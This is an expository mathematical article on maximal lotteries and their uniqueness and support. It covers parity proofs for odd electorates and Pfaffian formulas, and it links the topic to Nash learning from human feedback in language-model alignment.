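# Uniqueness and support of maximal lotteries and the bipartisan set

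## From pairwise votes to maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over a set of alternatives that no other distribution beats in expected pairwise votes. The idea comes from social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet described how majority preferences can run in a circle, so that whichever alternative a group picks, a majority would prefer another. A suitably weighted random choice among several alternatives avoids this problem, at least on average. Germain Kreweras had the idea in 1965, and Fishburn (1984), in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, proposed it independently and studied it in much more detail. Others have rediscovered it since, and Brandt (2022), in *Stochastic Choice and Dynamics based on Pairwise Comparisons*, traces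 it under several names, including the "game theory method" in voting and the "von Neumann winner" in machine learning.

### The margin matrix

Brandl, Brandt and Stricker use an example with five voters and three alternatives, a, b and c, in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*. Two voters rank the alternatives a, b, c from best to worst, two rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, a, b.

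To compare a with b, count heads. Three voters put a above b and two put b above a, so a wins by one vote. That difference is the margin of a over b, or M(a,b) = 1. By the same count b beats c by 4 votes to 1, so M(b,c) = 3, and c beats a by 3 to 2, so M(c,a) = 1. Together the margins form the margin matrix M, with one row and one column for each alternative:

| M | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | 1 | −1 |
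| **b** | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| **c** | 1 | −3 | 0 |

The entry for x against y is always the negative of the entry for y against x, because one side's surplus of votes is the other side's deficit. A matrix with M(x,y) = −M(y,x) is called skew-symmetric, and most of what follows relies only on this property.

The majorities in the example form a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. Each voter has a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only in the totals. Whichever alternative the group chooses, a majority would have preferred another. Three of the five voters prefer c to a, four prefer b to c, and three prefer a to b.

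The matrix contains less information than the ballots. For example, adding two voters with exactly opposite rankings leaves every margin unchanged. M can count either voters or fractions of the electorate without affecting the results below, because dividing every entry by five changes no sign.

### A lottery that no alternative beats

A lottery p gives each alternative x a probability p(x), and the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that p competes against a single alternative y. Draw x at random from p, look up M(x,y), and average over the draws. The result is the expected margin of p against y:

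Σₓ p(x) M(x,y)

Doing this for every y in turn gives a row of numbers, written pᵀM. A maximal lottery is a lottery for which none of these numbers is negative, or in short

pᵀM ≥ 0.

The definition's condition on single alternatives extends to lotteries. The expected margin of p against any lottery q is the average of the entries of pᵀM, weighted by q. These entries are non-negative, so the average is too. The expected number of voters who prefer the outcome of p to that of q is therefore at least as large as the expected number who prefer the outcome of q.

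In the example, the lottery p = (3/5, 1/5, 1/5), which picks a three times in five and b and c once in five each, meets the condition:

- against a: (1/5)(−1) + (1/5)(1) = 0
- against b: (3/5)(1) + (1/5)(−3) = 0
- against c: (3/5)(−1) + (1/5)(3) = 0

The even lottery (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) loses to b by two thirds of a vote on average, since its expected margin against b is (1/3)(1) + (1/3)(−3) = −2/3.

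No other lottery is maximal. For this matrix, the three conditions are p(c) ≥ p(b), p(a) ≥ 3p(c) and 3p(b) ≥ p(a). Together they give p(a) ≥ 3p(c) ≥ 3p(b) ≥ p(a). This chain starts and ends with p(a), so every inequality must be an equality, and a has exactly three times the probability of b and of c.

In any cycle of three, each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Here a gets by far the largest probability, even though it wins one contest by a single vote and loses the other by a single vote, because the only big victory is b's over c. A small probability on b is enough to offset a's loss to c. But c loses to b by so much that even a small probability on c has to be offset by a large probability on a, which beats b by only one vote.

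The support of a lottery is the set of alternatives to which it gives positive probability. Here the support is {a, b, c}. If we keep only the signs of the majorities and discard their sizes, b's win over c counts as 1 instead of 3. The three alternatives are then symmetric, so the maximal lottery is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

### When one alternative beats all the others

A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other one in a pairwise majority vote. When there is one, the only maximal lottery assigns it probability 1. Let w be the winner. The lottery that always picks w is maximal because every margin in w's row is positive, apart from the zero against itself. Any lottery that gives some probability to other alternatives has a negative expected margin against w, since each of those alternatives loses to w, so it is not maximal.

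Changing one ballot in the five-voter example produces this case. If the last voter ranks a, c, b instead of c, a, b, then a still beats b by 3 votes to 2 and now beats c by the same score. The probability of a rises from 3/5 to 1.

A maximal lottery does not assign probability in proportion to first-place votes. Brandl and Brandt (2021), in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, give an example with 900 voters, of whom 600 rank one alternative first and 300 rank it last. That alternative beats both of its rivals by 600 votes to 300, so it receives probability 1. Choosing the favourite of a randomly drawn voter would instead give the minority's favourites a total probability of one in three. Maximal lotteries randomise only when a cycle or a tie leaves no alternative that beats every other by a majority.

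### The game and why it always has a solution

The proof that every margin matrix has a maximal lottery uses game theory. Two players each name an alternative without seeing the other's choice. If the first names x and the second names y, the second pays the first M(x,y), where a negative amount means that the first pays the second. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss. It is also symmetric, because exchanging the two players' choices only changes the sign of the payment.

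Rivest and Shen, in *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory*, use the game to compare voting systems. Each player is a voting system, not a voter, and picks a winner from the same ballots, which the voters have already cast. The margins measure which pick the voters prefer.

A player may choose at random, and then a strategy is simply a lottery. Let v be the largest average payment that the first player can guarantee against every possible opponent:

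v = max over p of (min over q of pᵀMq)

The number v is the value of the game. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that, in a finite zero-sum game with random strategies, v is also the lowest expected payoff to which the second player can hold the first. By skew-symmetry, pᵀMq = −qᵀMp, so the second player can also guarantee at most v. Since the game is zero-sum, the lowest expected payoff to which they can hold the first player is −v. Hence v = −v, and the value is 0. Brandt gives this derivation.

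It follows that some lottery p guarantees the first player at least 0 on average whatever the opponent does. Such a lottery is maximal by definition, so every margin matrix M has at least one maximal lottery. The argument does not depend on how M was obtained, so the conclusion holds even if individual voters have ties in their rankings or cyclic preferences.

Any two maximal lotteries form a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Each lottery guarantees its player an expected payoff of at least 0, whatever the opponent does. Since the two payoffs add up to zero, both players get exactly 0, and neither can get more by switching.

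Every alternative in the support of a maximal lottery p earns exactly 0 against p. This equalising property explains the zeros in the check of (3/5, 1/5, 1/5). By skew-symmetry, a lottery played against itself has expected margin pᵀMp = 0. This margin is the average, weighted by p, of the entries of pᵀM over the support. None of these entries is negative, so they must all be 0. An alternative outside the support can earn 0 or less.

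The probabilities in a maximal lottery p must be non-negative, sum to 1 and satisfy pᵀM ≥ 0. These conditions are all linear in p, so linear programming can find a maximal lottery in time polynomial in the number of alternatives.

One can also approximate a maximal lottery without writing down the matrix. Brandl and Brandt fill an urn with balls, each labelled with an alternative. In each round, a random voter draws two balls, declares the preferred one the winner and relabels the other to match. Occasionally a random ball gets a random label, which stops any alternative from vanishing permanently. With enough balls and rare enough random relabelling, the long-run frequencies of the winners settle close to a maximal lottery.

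### The same game with a language model's responses

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (NLHF; Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) applies this game to training language models. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses people's comparisons to fit a score for each response and then trains the model towards high scores. NLHF instead fits a preference model, which estimates the probability P(y ≻ y′) that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y′ for a given prompt. It then trains towards a policy, meaning a distribution over responses, whose worst result against any rival policy is as good as possible. The responses are the alternatives and the policy is the lottery. Because P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) add up to 1, P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 changes sign when the two responses are swapped, so it serves as the margin. If a, b and c were three responses and the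 five voters were the annotators, the probabilities would be 3/5 for a over b, 4/5 for b over c and 3/5 for c over a. Subtracting one half gives 1/10, 3/10 and 1/10, which are the example's margins divided by ten, so the equilibrium policy gives response a 60% of the time and b and c 20% each. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) states the general equivalence: for one prompt, finitely many candidate responses and no regularisation, the NLHF solution is the maximal lottery of that prompt's margin game. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) states the same result. Practical training adds regularisation, a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which shifts the equilibrium.

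In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) proved a version of the result that allows for indifference. A person who likes two responses equally counts as half a vote for each. If such people pick at random when asked to choose, ordinary comparison data already reflect this split.

They also tested this on a small model, Gemma 2 2B, using a prompt that asks for a favourite colour and 2,048 simulated comparisons for each population of voters. In one population, two voters in five ranked red, green, blue and the other three ranked blue, red, green. Blue is the Condorcet winner, yet the RLHF model answered red almost every time, because RLHF in effect rewards the number of pairwise wins summed over all voters. For every five voters, red has 7 wins and blue has 6. A model trained by self-play, using an algorithm from the NLHF family, answered blue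 almost every time. When the preferences formed a symmetric three-way cycle, the self-play model gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on one colour, green in that run, although the preferences favoured none. The experiment shows gradient training reaching the lottery that the theory predicts, but choosing among three one-word answers is much simpler than generating open-ended text.

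The existence proof and the NLHF objective each yield a maximal lottery, but neither guarantees that it is unique. If there are only two alternatives and they have equally many supporters, their margin is 0 and every lottery over them is maximal, including the two that always pick the same alternative. A voting rule or training run that stops at "some equilibrium" could then return any of these lotteries. The five-voter example had exactly one maximal lottery, which gave positive probability to all three alternatives. How many maximal lotteries does a margin matrix have in general, and to which alternatives do they give positive probability?

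## Why an odd number of voters gives one maximal lottery

If the number of voters is odd and every voter strictly prefers one alternative to the other in each pair, there is exactly one maximal lottery. *A theorem on symmetric two-player zero-sum games* (Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton, 1997) proves more generally that such a game has a unique equilibrium whenever every off-diagonal payoff is an odd integer.

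Odd electorates always meet this condition. Suppose n voters compare x with y and k of them prefer x. The other n − k prefer y, so the margin is k − (n − k) = 2k − n. Since 2k is even, the margin is odd whenever n is odd. A tie is a margin of 0, which is even, so an odd electorate never has a pairwise tie. But having no ties does not guarantee that the maximal lottery is unique.

### Two maximal lotteries without a tie

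Suppose that fourteen voters compare four alternatives and produce these margins:

| M | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| **b** | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **c** | 2 | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| **d** | −2 | −2 | 4 | 0 |

We can build such an electorate from pairs of voters. Suppose one voter ranks x, y, u, v and another ranks v, u, x, y. Their votes cancel on every pair of alternatives except x and y, where x wins by 2. Seven such pairs of voters produce the whole table, including two for d's larger win over c.

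The alternatives a, b and c form a symmetric cycle, so the lottery p = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) has expected margin 0 against each of them. Its expected margin against d is (1/3)(2 + 2 − 4) = 0, so p is maximal. The lottery q = (1/2, 0, 1/4, 1/4) also has expected margin 0 against all four alternatives, so it is maximal too. Any mixture of p and q is also maximal, because an average of non-negative margins is non-negative. A margin matrix therefore has either one maximal lottery or infinitely many.

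The lottery p gives d probability 0, yet d draws with p because the margins of a, b and c against d happen to add up to 0 (2 + 2 − 4 = 0). With an odd number of voters, each of these margins would be odd, and three odd numbers cannot add up to 0. The proof of the theorem extends this argument to any number of alternatives and to lotteries with unequal probabilities.

### From two lotteries to an unused alternative that draws

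A maximal lottery is quasi-strict if every alternative outside its support has a strictly negative expected margin against it. In the example, p is not quasi-strict because d is outside its support and has an expected margin of zero against it. The first step of the proof is to show that whenever there are two different maximal lotteries, some maximal lottery is not quasi-strict.

Every alternative in the support of q earns exactly 0 against p, by the same argument that gives the equalising property. Two maximal lotteries have expected margin 0 against each other, and an average of non-negative entries is 0 only if every entry with positive weight is 0. Likewise, every alternative in the support of p earns exactly 0 against q.

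Now suppose that the two supports differ. Then some alternative i is in one support but not the other. If i is in the support of q but not of p, then i earns 0 against p, so p is not quasi-strict. If i is in the support of p but not of q, then q is not quasi-strict for the same reason.

The remaining case is that p and q have the same support S but different probabilities. If p draws with some alternative outside S, it is not quasi-strict and there is nothing left to prove. Otherwise p has a positive expected margin against every alternative outside S. Start at p and move in a straight line away from q:

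r(t) = p + t(p − q), with t growing from 0.

The entries of r(t) always add up to 1, because those of p − q add up to 0. Every alternative in S earns 0 against both p and q, so it earns 0 against r(t) for every t. Some alternative has a smaller probability in p than in q, and its probability in r(t) falls steadily as t grows. Stop as soon as one of two things happens:

- the probability of some alternative in S reaches 0, or
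- the expected margin of r(t) against some alternative outside S reaches 0.

At that point all probabilities and expected margins are nonnegative, so r(t) is still a maximal lottery. In the first case, an alternative has just left the support and still has an expected margin of 0 against r(t). In the second, an alternative that was never in the support now has an expected margin of 0. Either way r(t) is not quasi-strict, which completes the first step.

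In the fourteen-voter example, two different mixtures of p and q both give all four alternatives positive probability. Extended in one direction, the line through these mixtures ends at p, where d has probability zero. In the other direction, it ends at q, where b has probability zero.

Brandl (2016), in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, treats this step as well known and proves the converse, that a unique equilibrium is always quasi-strict. The converse relies on the equalizer theorem, which for maximal lotteries means that an alternative that draws with every maximal lottery must appear in at least one of them. So if p is the only maximal lottery, no unused alternative can draw with it, because some other maximal lottery would then have to use that alternative.

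### From the draw to a singular submatrix

The second step restates the draw as a fact about determinants. The determinant of a square matrix is a sum of products, each with a plus or minus sign and each containing one entry from every row and every column. It is 0 exactly when multiplying the matrix by some non-zero vector gives only zeros, in which case the matrix is called singular.

Let r be a maximal lottery with support S, and let i be an alternative outside S that earns 0 against r. A principal submatrix of M keeps the same chosen alternatives as rows and as columns. Consider two of them:

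- The submatrix on S. Every alternative in S earns 0 against r, and the alternatives left out have probability 0 and contribute nothing. So r, restricted to S, sends this submatrix to zero.
- The submatrix on S and i together. The lottery gives i probability 0, so the new row changes none of the earlier sums. The new column adds one more sum, the expected margin against i, and this is 0 as well.

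Both submatrices are singular. Their sizes are consecutive whole numbers, so one of them is even. This proves a lemma that holds for every margin matrix, whatever the number of voters:

If there is more than one maximal lottery, some even-sized principal submatrix of M is singular.

In the fourteen-voter example, S is {a, b, c} and i is d, so the even-sized singular submatrix is the whole 4 × 4 table.

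With three alternatives, the only even-sized principal submatrices have size 2. Each has determinant M(x,y)², which is 0 only if x and y tie. By the lemma, the maximal lottery is therefore unique if there are no ties, even if the number of voters is even. With four or more alternatives, an even number of voters may give more than one maximal lottery even without ties, as the example shows.

The converse of the lemma is false. If one alternative beats all the others and two of the losers tie, the submatrix on those two is singular, but there is still only one maximal lottery, which always picks the Condorcet winner.

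### Why odd margins rule this out

The third step is to show that a principal submatrix of even size is never singular when the margins are odd. The determinant of an integer matrix is computed using only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so its parity depends only on the parity of the entries. Replacing every odd margin with 1 therefore preserves the determinant's parity. This turns a principal submatrix of size k into the all-ones matrix minus the identity, which has 0 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else.

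Its determinant takes three operations:

1. Add all the other rows to the first row. Each column contains k − 1 ones, so every entry of the first row becomes k − 1. The determinant does not change.
2. Take the factor k − 1 out of the first row, which leaves a row of ones.
3. Subtract this row of ones from every other row. Each of them now has −1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere.

All entries below the diagonal are now 0, so the determinant is (k − 1)(−1)ᵏ⁻¹, the product of the diagonal entries and the factor taken out. If k is even, this equals −(k − 1), which is odd. For k = 4, it is −3. The determinant of the original submatrix must therefore also be odd, so it is not 0 and the submatrix is not singular.

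This contradicts the lemma, so an odd electorate with strict preferences cannot have two maximal lotteries. It has at least one by the minimax theorem.

The argument also proves that this lottery is quasi-strict, meaning that every alternative with probability 0 strictly loses to it in expectation. The second step needed only one maximal lottery and one alternative with probability 0 that draws with it, and the third step shows that no such pair exists when the number of voters is odd. In *Reinforcement learning from comparisons*, Laslier and Laslier (2018) state quasi-strictness for tournaments, where every win counts +1 and every loss −1.

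Thananopavarn (2024), in *Nash Equilibria of Rock Paper Scissors Variants*, gives a different parity proof for tournaments that doesn't compare supports. It scores a win as 2, a draw as 1 and a loss as 0, which adds 1 to every entry of M. The new matrix has 1s on the diagonal and even numbers everywhere else. The product along the diagonal is the only odd term in the determinant, so the determinant is odd for matrices of every size, not just even sizes.

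Let T be the set of alternatives that draw with a maximal lottery p. On T, the probabilities of p solve a system of equations in which each alternative scores exactly 1 on average. The system has only one solution because its determinant is not 0. Parity also makes the numerator of every probability in that solution odd, so none is 0 and p uses every alternative in T. Any maximal lottery q can use only alternatives that draw with p, so its support lies in T. Since p uses all of T, each alternative in T draws with q. Hence q solves the same equations and must equal p. The proof works for odd margins of any size, because 1 plus an odd number is even.

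### Why the support has odd size

Let S be the support of the maximal lottery in an odd electorate. Every alternative in S earns 0 against the lottery, so the submatrix on S is singular. No even-sized principal submatrix is singular, so S has an odd number of members. It has one member if there is a Condorcet winner and at least three otherwise. A lottery between two alternatives cannot be maximal, because one of them beats the other and would earn more than 0 against the lottery.

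Odd sizes do not run into the same obstacle, because a skew-symmetric matrix A of odd size k is always singular. Transposing A leaves its determinant unchanged, but it also reverses the sign of every entry, which multiplies the determinant by (−1)ᵏ. So det A = (−1)ᵏ det A. For odd k, this means det A = −det A, so det A = 0. An odd set of alternatives therefore always has a non-zero vector of weights that draws with every member, but this vector gives a lottery only if all the weights have the same sign.

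Brandl proves that the support of any unique maximal lottery is odd, even when the electorate is not. Suppose that the only maximal lottery p had an even support S. Remove one alternative i from S. An odd number of alternatives remains, so some non-zero vector v of weights on them draws with all of them. Now add a small multiple of v to p and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Three checks show that the new lottery is also maximal:

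- Against the alternatives in S other than i, the expected margin stays at 0.
- Against i it may change, but using −v instead of v reverses the direction of the change, so one of the two choices keeps it from falling below 0.
- Against the alternatives outside S it was strictly positive, because a unique maximal lottery is quasi-strict, and a small enough change keeps it positive.

The new lottery differs from p because p gives weight to i and v does not, so p is not the only maximal lottery. The result can fail without symmetry. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, the unique optimal strategy uses two actions, an even number.

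### A formula for the probabilities

The equalising property explains why, in a cycle of three, each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The lottery must draw with each alternative:

- against a: p(c) M(c,a) = p(b) M(a,b)
- against b: p(a) M(a,b) = p(c) M(b,c)
- against c: p(b) M(b,c) = p(a) M(c,a)

The solution is

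p(a) : p(b) : p(c) = M(b,c) : M(c,a) : M(a,b).

For larger supports, the Pfaffian replaces the single margin. It is defined for skew-symmetric matrices of even size, and Geiger, Knebel and Frey (2018), in *Topologically robust zero-sum games and Pfaffian orientation*, explain it through perfect matchings, the ways of dividing all the alternatives into pairs. The alternatives are numbered, and each pair is written with the smaller number first. Each matching contributes the product of its pairs' margins, with a plus sign if an even number of swaps of two numbers would put the pairs, written in a row, in increasing order, and a minus sign if an odd number would. The Pfaffian is the sum of these signed products.

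Two alternatives have only one matching, so the Pfaffian is M(1,2). Four have three matchings:

Pf(M) = M(1,2)M(3,4) − M(1,3)M(2,4) + M(1,4)M(2,3)

The middle term has a minus sign because putting 1, 3, 2, 4 in order takes one swap. The determinant is the square of the Pfaffian, so the matrix is singular exactly when the Pfaffian is 0. For the fourteen-voter table, the Pfaffian is (2)(−4) − (−2)(2) + (2)(2) = −8 + 4 + 4 = 0. This coincidence is why the table has a second maximal lottery.

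Now let S be the support of the maximal lottery in an odd electorate, with its members numbered from 1. Removing alternative i leaves an even number of alternatives, so the rest has a Pfaffian. The formula is

p(i) is proportional to (−1)ⁱ⁺¹ Pf(M on S without i).

Call the numbers on the right r(i). They draw with every alternative j in S, and one way to see this is to imagine an exact copy of j, added as the last alternative. The enlarged set has even size. In any perfect matching the copy has some partner i, against which i has margin M(i,j), and the remaining alternatives pair up among themselves. Grouping the matchings by the copy's partner gives

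Pf(enlarged matrix) = Σᵢ r(i) M(i,j).

The right-hand side is the total margin of the weights r against j. The enlarged matrix has identical rows for j and its copy, so it is singular and its Pfaffian is 0. Hence the weights r draw with j. Only multiples of r draw with every j in S, because removing any one alternative leaves a non-singular submatrix. Dividing r by the sum of the r(i) therefore gives the lottery.

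For the five-voter example, number a, b and c as 1, 2 and 3. Removing a leaves M(b,c) = 3. Removing b leaves M(a,c) = −1, which the sign in the formula changes to 1. Removing c leaves M(a,b) = 1. The total is 5, so the probabilities of a, b and c are again 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

Thananopavarn describes a game with five options for which the formula requires more calculation. Two options, x and y, and a group of three, z₁, z₂ and z₃, form a large cycle: x beats y, y beats everything in the group, and everything in the group beats x. Within the group, z₁ beats z₂, z₂ beats z₃, and z₃ beats z₁. Every win counts as 1. Removing x leaves y and the group, with Pfaffian (1)(1) − (1)(−1) + (1)(1) = 3. Removing z₁ leaves x, y, z₂ and z₃, with Pfaffian (1)(1) − (−1)(1) + (−1)(1) = 1. The other options follow the same pattern, so the weights are 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the probabilities are 1/3, 1/3, 1/9,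 1/9 and 1/9. A direct argument gives the same result, since x, y and the group each get a third, and the group divides its third equally.

These probabilities all have odd numerators and odd denominators, which follows from the formula. A set of k alternatives, with k even, has (k − 1)(k − 3)···3·1 perfect matchings (1 for two alternatives, 3 for four, 15 for six), which is odd because every factor is odd. When the margins are odd, each matching contributes an odd product, so the Pfaffian is a sum of an odd number of odd terms. It is therefore odd and so nonzero, which confirms the third step of the proof by another route. Every r(i) is thus an odd integer. The support has odd size, so the sum of the r(i) is also odd. With an odd number of voters, every positive probability is therefore a ratio of two odd integers and cannot be, for example, 1/2, 1/4 or 2/5.

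The same parity argument limits how close an unused alternative can come to drawing with the lottery. Let Q be the sum of the sizes of the r(i). The lottery's expected margin against an unused alternative is a sum of an odd number of odd products, divided by Q. The numerator is odd, so the expected margin is at least 1/Q, though it can be very small when Q is large.

The formula applies once the support is known. On a larger odd set, the r(i) may have mixed signs, and then no lottery draws with every member. This cannot happen with three alternatives in a cycle, because each r(i) is a single margin and all three have the same sign. With five, each r(i) is a signed sum of three products, so its sign can depend on the sizes of the margins. Geiger and colleagues demonstrate this with a population model in which exactly the strategies in the equilibrium's support survive. In rock-paper-scissors-lizard-spock,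 where each of five strategies beats two others, all five survive if every win counts the same. For some other win sizes, two die out, even though each strategy still beats the same two others.

### How the theorem developed

The first observation of this kind dates from 1945, when, according to Brandl, Irving Kaplansky noted that a symmetric zero-sum game with an even number of actions cannot have a unique optimal strategy that uses all of them. Fifty years later, Kaplansky showed that a unique optimal strategy uses every action exactly when the Pfaffians that remain after removing one action at a time alternate in sign. This is equivalent to all the r(i) having the same sign, since the factor (−1)ⁱ⁺¹ in the formula cancels the alternation.

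Fisher and Ryan proved in 1992 that every tournament game has a unique optimal strategy. Laslier and Laslier point out that this proof used linear algebra, whereas Laffond and colleagues used a direct parity argument. The 1997 theorem extended uniqueness from payoffs of +1 and −1 to all odd integers. This extension is crucial for voting because it covers the margins of an odd electorate's majorities as well as their directions.

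Le Breton (2005), in *On the Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, replaced oddness with a more general congruence condition, which restricts the remainders that the payoffs leave when divided by a whole number.

Maimon (2025), in *Different Forms of Imbalance in Strongly Playable Discrete Games I*, proved that an even-sized skew-symmetric matrix is non-singular whenever every off-diagonal entry is a ratio of odd integers, such as 1/3 or −5/7. This follows from the integer case because the denominators have an odd common multiple, and multiplying the matrix by it turns every off-diagonal entry into an odd integer. Multiplying every margin by the same positive number does not change the maximal lotteries.

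### What the theorem needs and what it does not

The parity proof requires an odd number of voters with a strict preference between each pair of alternatives. If one of five voters is indifferent between x and y, or leaves the comparison blank, only four votes count for that pair, so the margin is even. It may then be 0, and there may be more than one maximal lottery.

Voters do not need consistent rankings, because the proof treats each pair separately and a voter with cyclic preferences still adds one vote to each. The number of voters can also differ between pairs, as long as it is odd for each pair. For example, if five people compared a with b and seven others compared b with c, both margins would still be odd.

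An odd number of voters guarantees a unique maximal lottery, but an even number can also give one. Counting each of the five voters in the earlier example twice gives ten voters and doubles the margins from 1, 3 and 1 to 2, 6 and 2, but (3/5, 1/5, 1/5) is still the unique maximal lottery. Copying the whole electorate any number of times leaves the outcome unchanged, a property that Brandl and Brandt (2026) call homogeneity in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*. An even electorate with a Condorcet winner also has just one maximal lottery.

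The maximal lottery is also unique if dividing all the margins by one common number turns them into odd integers. The doubled electorate of ten voters meets this condition, because halving its margins of 2, 6 and 2 gives 1, 3 and 1. The fourteen-voter table does not, because halving its margins gives 1 for every win except d's win over c, which becomes 2.

If an electorate of strict voters has several maximal lotteries, the theorem implies that its size is even. Adding any strict voter makes the size odd and so leaves exactly one maximal lottery. Brandl and Brandt stress that this holds whatever ranking the new voter has, and that almost all common voting rules without randomisation lack this property. Under plurality rule, for example, two alternatives that tie for the most first places remain tied if the new voter ranks a third alternative first.

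The new voter's ranking can still greatly affect which lottery remains. If a fifteenth voter joins the fourteen and ranks a, b, c, d, the unique maximal lottery gives a and c probability 3/7 each and b probability 1/7, and d loses to it by an expected 3/7 of a vote. If the voter ranks d, c, b, a instead, the lottery gives a probability 5/9, d 1/3 and c 1/9. Now b receives nothing and loses to the lottery by an expected margin of only 1/9 of a vote.

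## How often the lottery is unique and how many alternatives it uses

With an even number of voters, there can be more than one maximal lottery, but researchers often say that the lottery is almost always unique. This is true of margin matrices in two exact senses. The matrices with more than one maximal lottery have zero volume, and each of them has matrices with a unique maximal lottery arbitrarily close to it. These facts don't determine how often an election with 100 voters has more than one maximal lottery.

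### Almost always in the sense of volume

A margin matrix for m alternatives has m(m − 1)/2 free entries, one for each pair, so we can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. With three alternatives, the space is three-dimensional and the coordinates are M(a,b), M(b,c) and M(c,a). There can be more than one maximal lottery only if some principal submatrix of even size is singular, which here means that two alternatives tie. All matrices with more than one maximal lottery therefore lie on the three planes where one coordinate is 0. A plane has no volume, so a random point whose distribution has a density, such as one with three independent normal coordinates, misses all three planes with probability 1.

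Four alternatives give six coordinates. Six of the conditions are again ties, and the seventh sets the Pfaffian of the whole matrix to 0. This last condition defines a curved surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it, and the fourteen-voter example lies on it. Larger matrices have more such conditions, but always finitely many. Each condition sets a polynomial in the margins to 0, and none of these polynomials is 0 everywhere, because each has an odd value when the margins are odd. Each is therefore 0 only on a set of zero volume, and finitely many such sets together also have zero volume. Brandl concludes that the maximal lottery is unique with probability 1 whenever the margins have a joint density, even if they depend on each other. Mathematicians call margins that avoid such a set generic.

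### Almost always in the sense of closeness

In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) describe an electorate by its profile, the fraction of voters who hold each ranking. They prove that the set of profiles with exactly one maximal lottery is open and dense.

Dense means that every profile has another one arbitrarily close to it with a unique maximal lottery. We can find one by changing the fractions slightly so that they all become multiples of 1/k for some large odd number k. The new profile then describes k voters with strict preferences, and an odd number of such voters always gives a unique maximal lottery.

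The set of profiles with a unique maximal lottery is open, meaning that if a profile has a unique maximal lottery, so does every profile close enough to it. Bohnenblust, Karlin and Shapley proved this for all two-player zero-sum games in 1950. For maximal lotteries there is also a direct argument. Let p be the only maximal lottery and S its support. Every alternative outside S strictly loses to p, and the only weights on S that draw with every member of S are multiples of p, since otherwise we could shift p a little and get a second maximal lottery. If the margins change slightly, some weights on S still draw with all its members, because S has an odd number of members, and these weights are close to the old ones. They therefore stay positive, the alternatives outside S still lose, and the resulting lottery is again the only maximal one. Small changes can thus alter the probabilities but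 not the support.

This holds only for two-player games. *Is Having a Unique Equilibrium Robust?* shows that with more than two players, an arbitrarily small change in the payoffs can turn a game with one Nash equilibrium into one with several.

How small a change has to be depends on the profile. Copying the fourteen-voter electorate a thousand times and adding one voter gives 14,001 voters and a unique maximal lottery, but the added voter's ballot still has a large effect on the probabilities. If that voter ranks a, b, c, d, the lottery gives a, b and c about 1/3 each. If the voter ranks d, c, b, a, it gives a about 1/2, c and d about 1/4 each, and b nothing.

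For maximal lotteries, the polynomial equations imply that the exceptional matrices have zero volume. This does not follow from openness and density alone, because an open and dense set can have a small volume. For example, one can surround every fraction between 0 and 1 with an interval so tiny that the total length stays below one hundredth, and the intervals form an open and dense set.

Both meanings refer to the space of all margin matrices. A model of preferences with fewer free parameters than there are pairs of alternatives covers only a lower-dimensional part of that space, which could lie entirely inside the exceptional set. Electorates of a fixed size raise a similar problem.

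### How often a finite electorate ties

A fixed number of voters can produce only finitely many margin matrices, which form a grid. The set of margin matrices with more than one maximal lottery has zero volume, but it can still contain many of the grid points. If the number of voters is odd and every voter has strict preferences, it contains none of them, so the maximal lottery is unique.

Suppose that 100 voters compare two alternatives and each decides by tossing a fair coin. The chance of an exact 50–50 split is the number of ways to choose 50 voters out of 100, divided by 2¹⁰⁰, which is about 8%. With only two alternatives, every such tie makes all lotteries maximal. For an even number n of voters the chance is close to

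√(2/(πn)),

so 1,000 voters tie about 2.5% of the time and 10,000 voters about 0.8%. Cutting the frequency of ties to a tenth takes a hundred times as many voters.

Ties are most likely when each voter is equally likely to prefer either alternative. If each voter independently prefers the first alternative with probability 55%, 100 voters tie almost 5% of the time, but 1,000 voters tie only about once in 6,000 elections. Ties are a serious possibility when the electorate is small or opinion is almost evenly divided.

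With more alternatives, more pairs can tie. Ten alternatives form 45 pairs, so if 100 voters each pick a ranking at random, 3.6 pairs tie on average. Many of these ties leave the maximal lottery unique, such as ties among alternatives that all lose to a Condorcet winner. Counting tied pairs therefore overstates how often there are several maximal lotteries.

### Brandl's formula for the support

Once the lottery is unique, its support has an odd number of members. Brandl determined how likely each odd-sized set is when the margins are random, under two conditions on their distribution:

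- Symmetry: choose any set T of alternatives and reverse every margin between a member of T and a non-member. The distribution of the whole matrix must stay the same.
- Regularity: the maximal lottery must be unique with probability 1.

For m alternatives, each odd-sized set is then the support with probability 2^(−(m−1)). There are 2^(m−1) such sets, so the probabilities add up to 1.

With three alternatives, there are four odd-sized sets, the three single alternatives and the full set. Each has probability 1/4, so there is a Condorcet winner with probability 3/4 and a cycle with probability 1/4. With five alternatives, there are sixteen odd-sized sets. Five have one member, ten have three and one has five, so the probabilities of these sizes are 5/16, 10/16 and 1/16.

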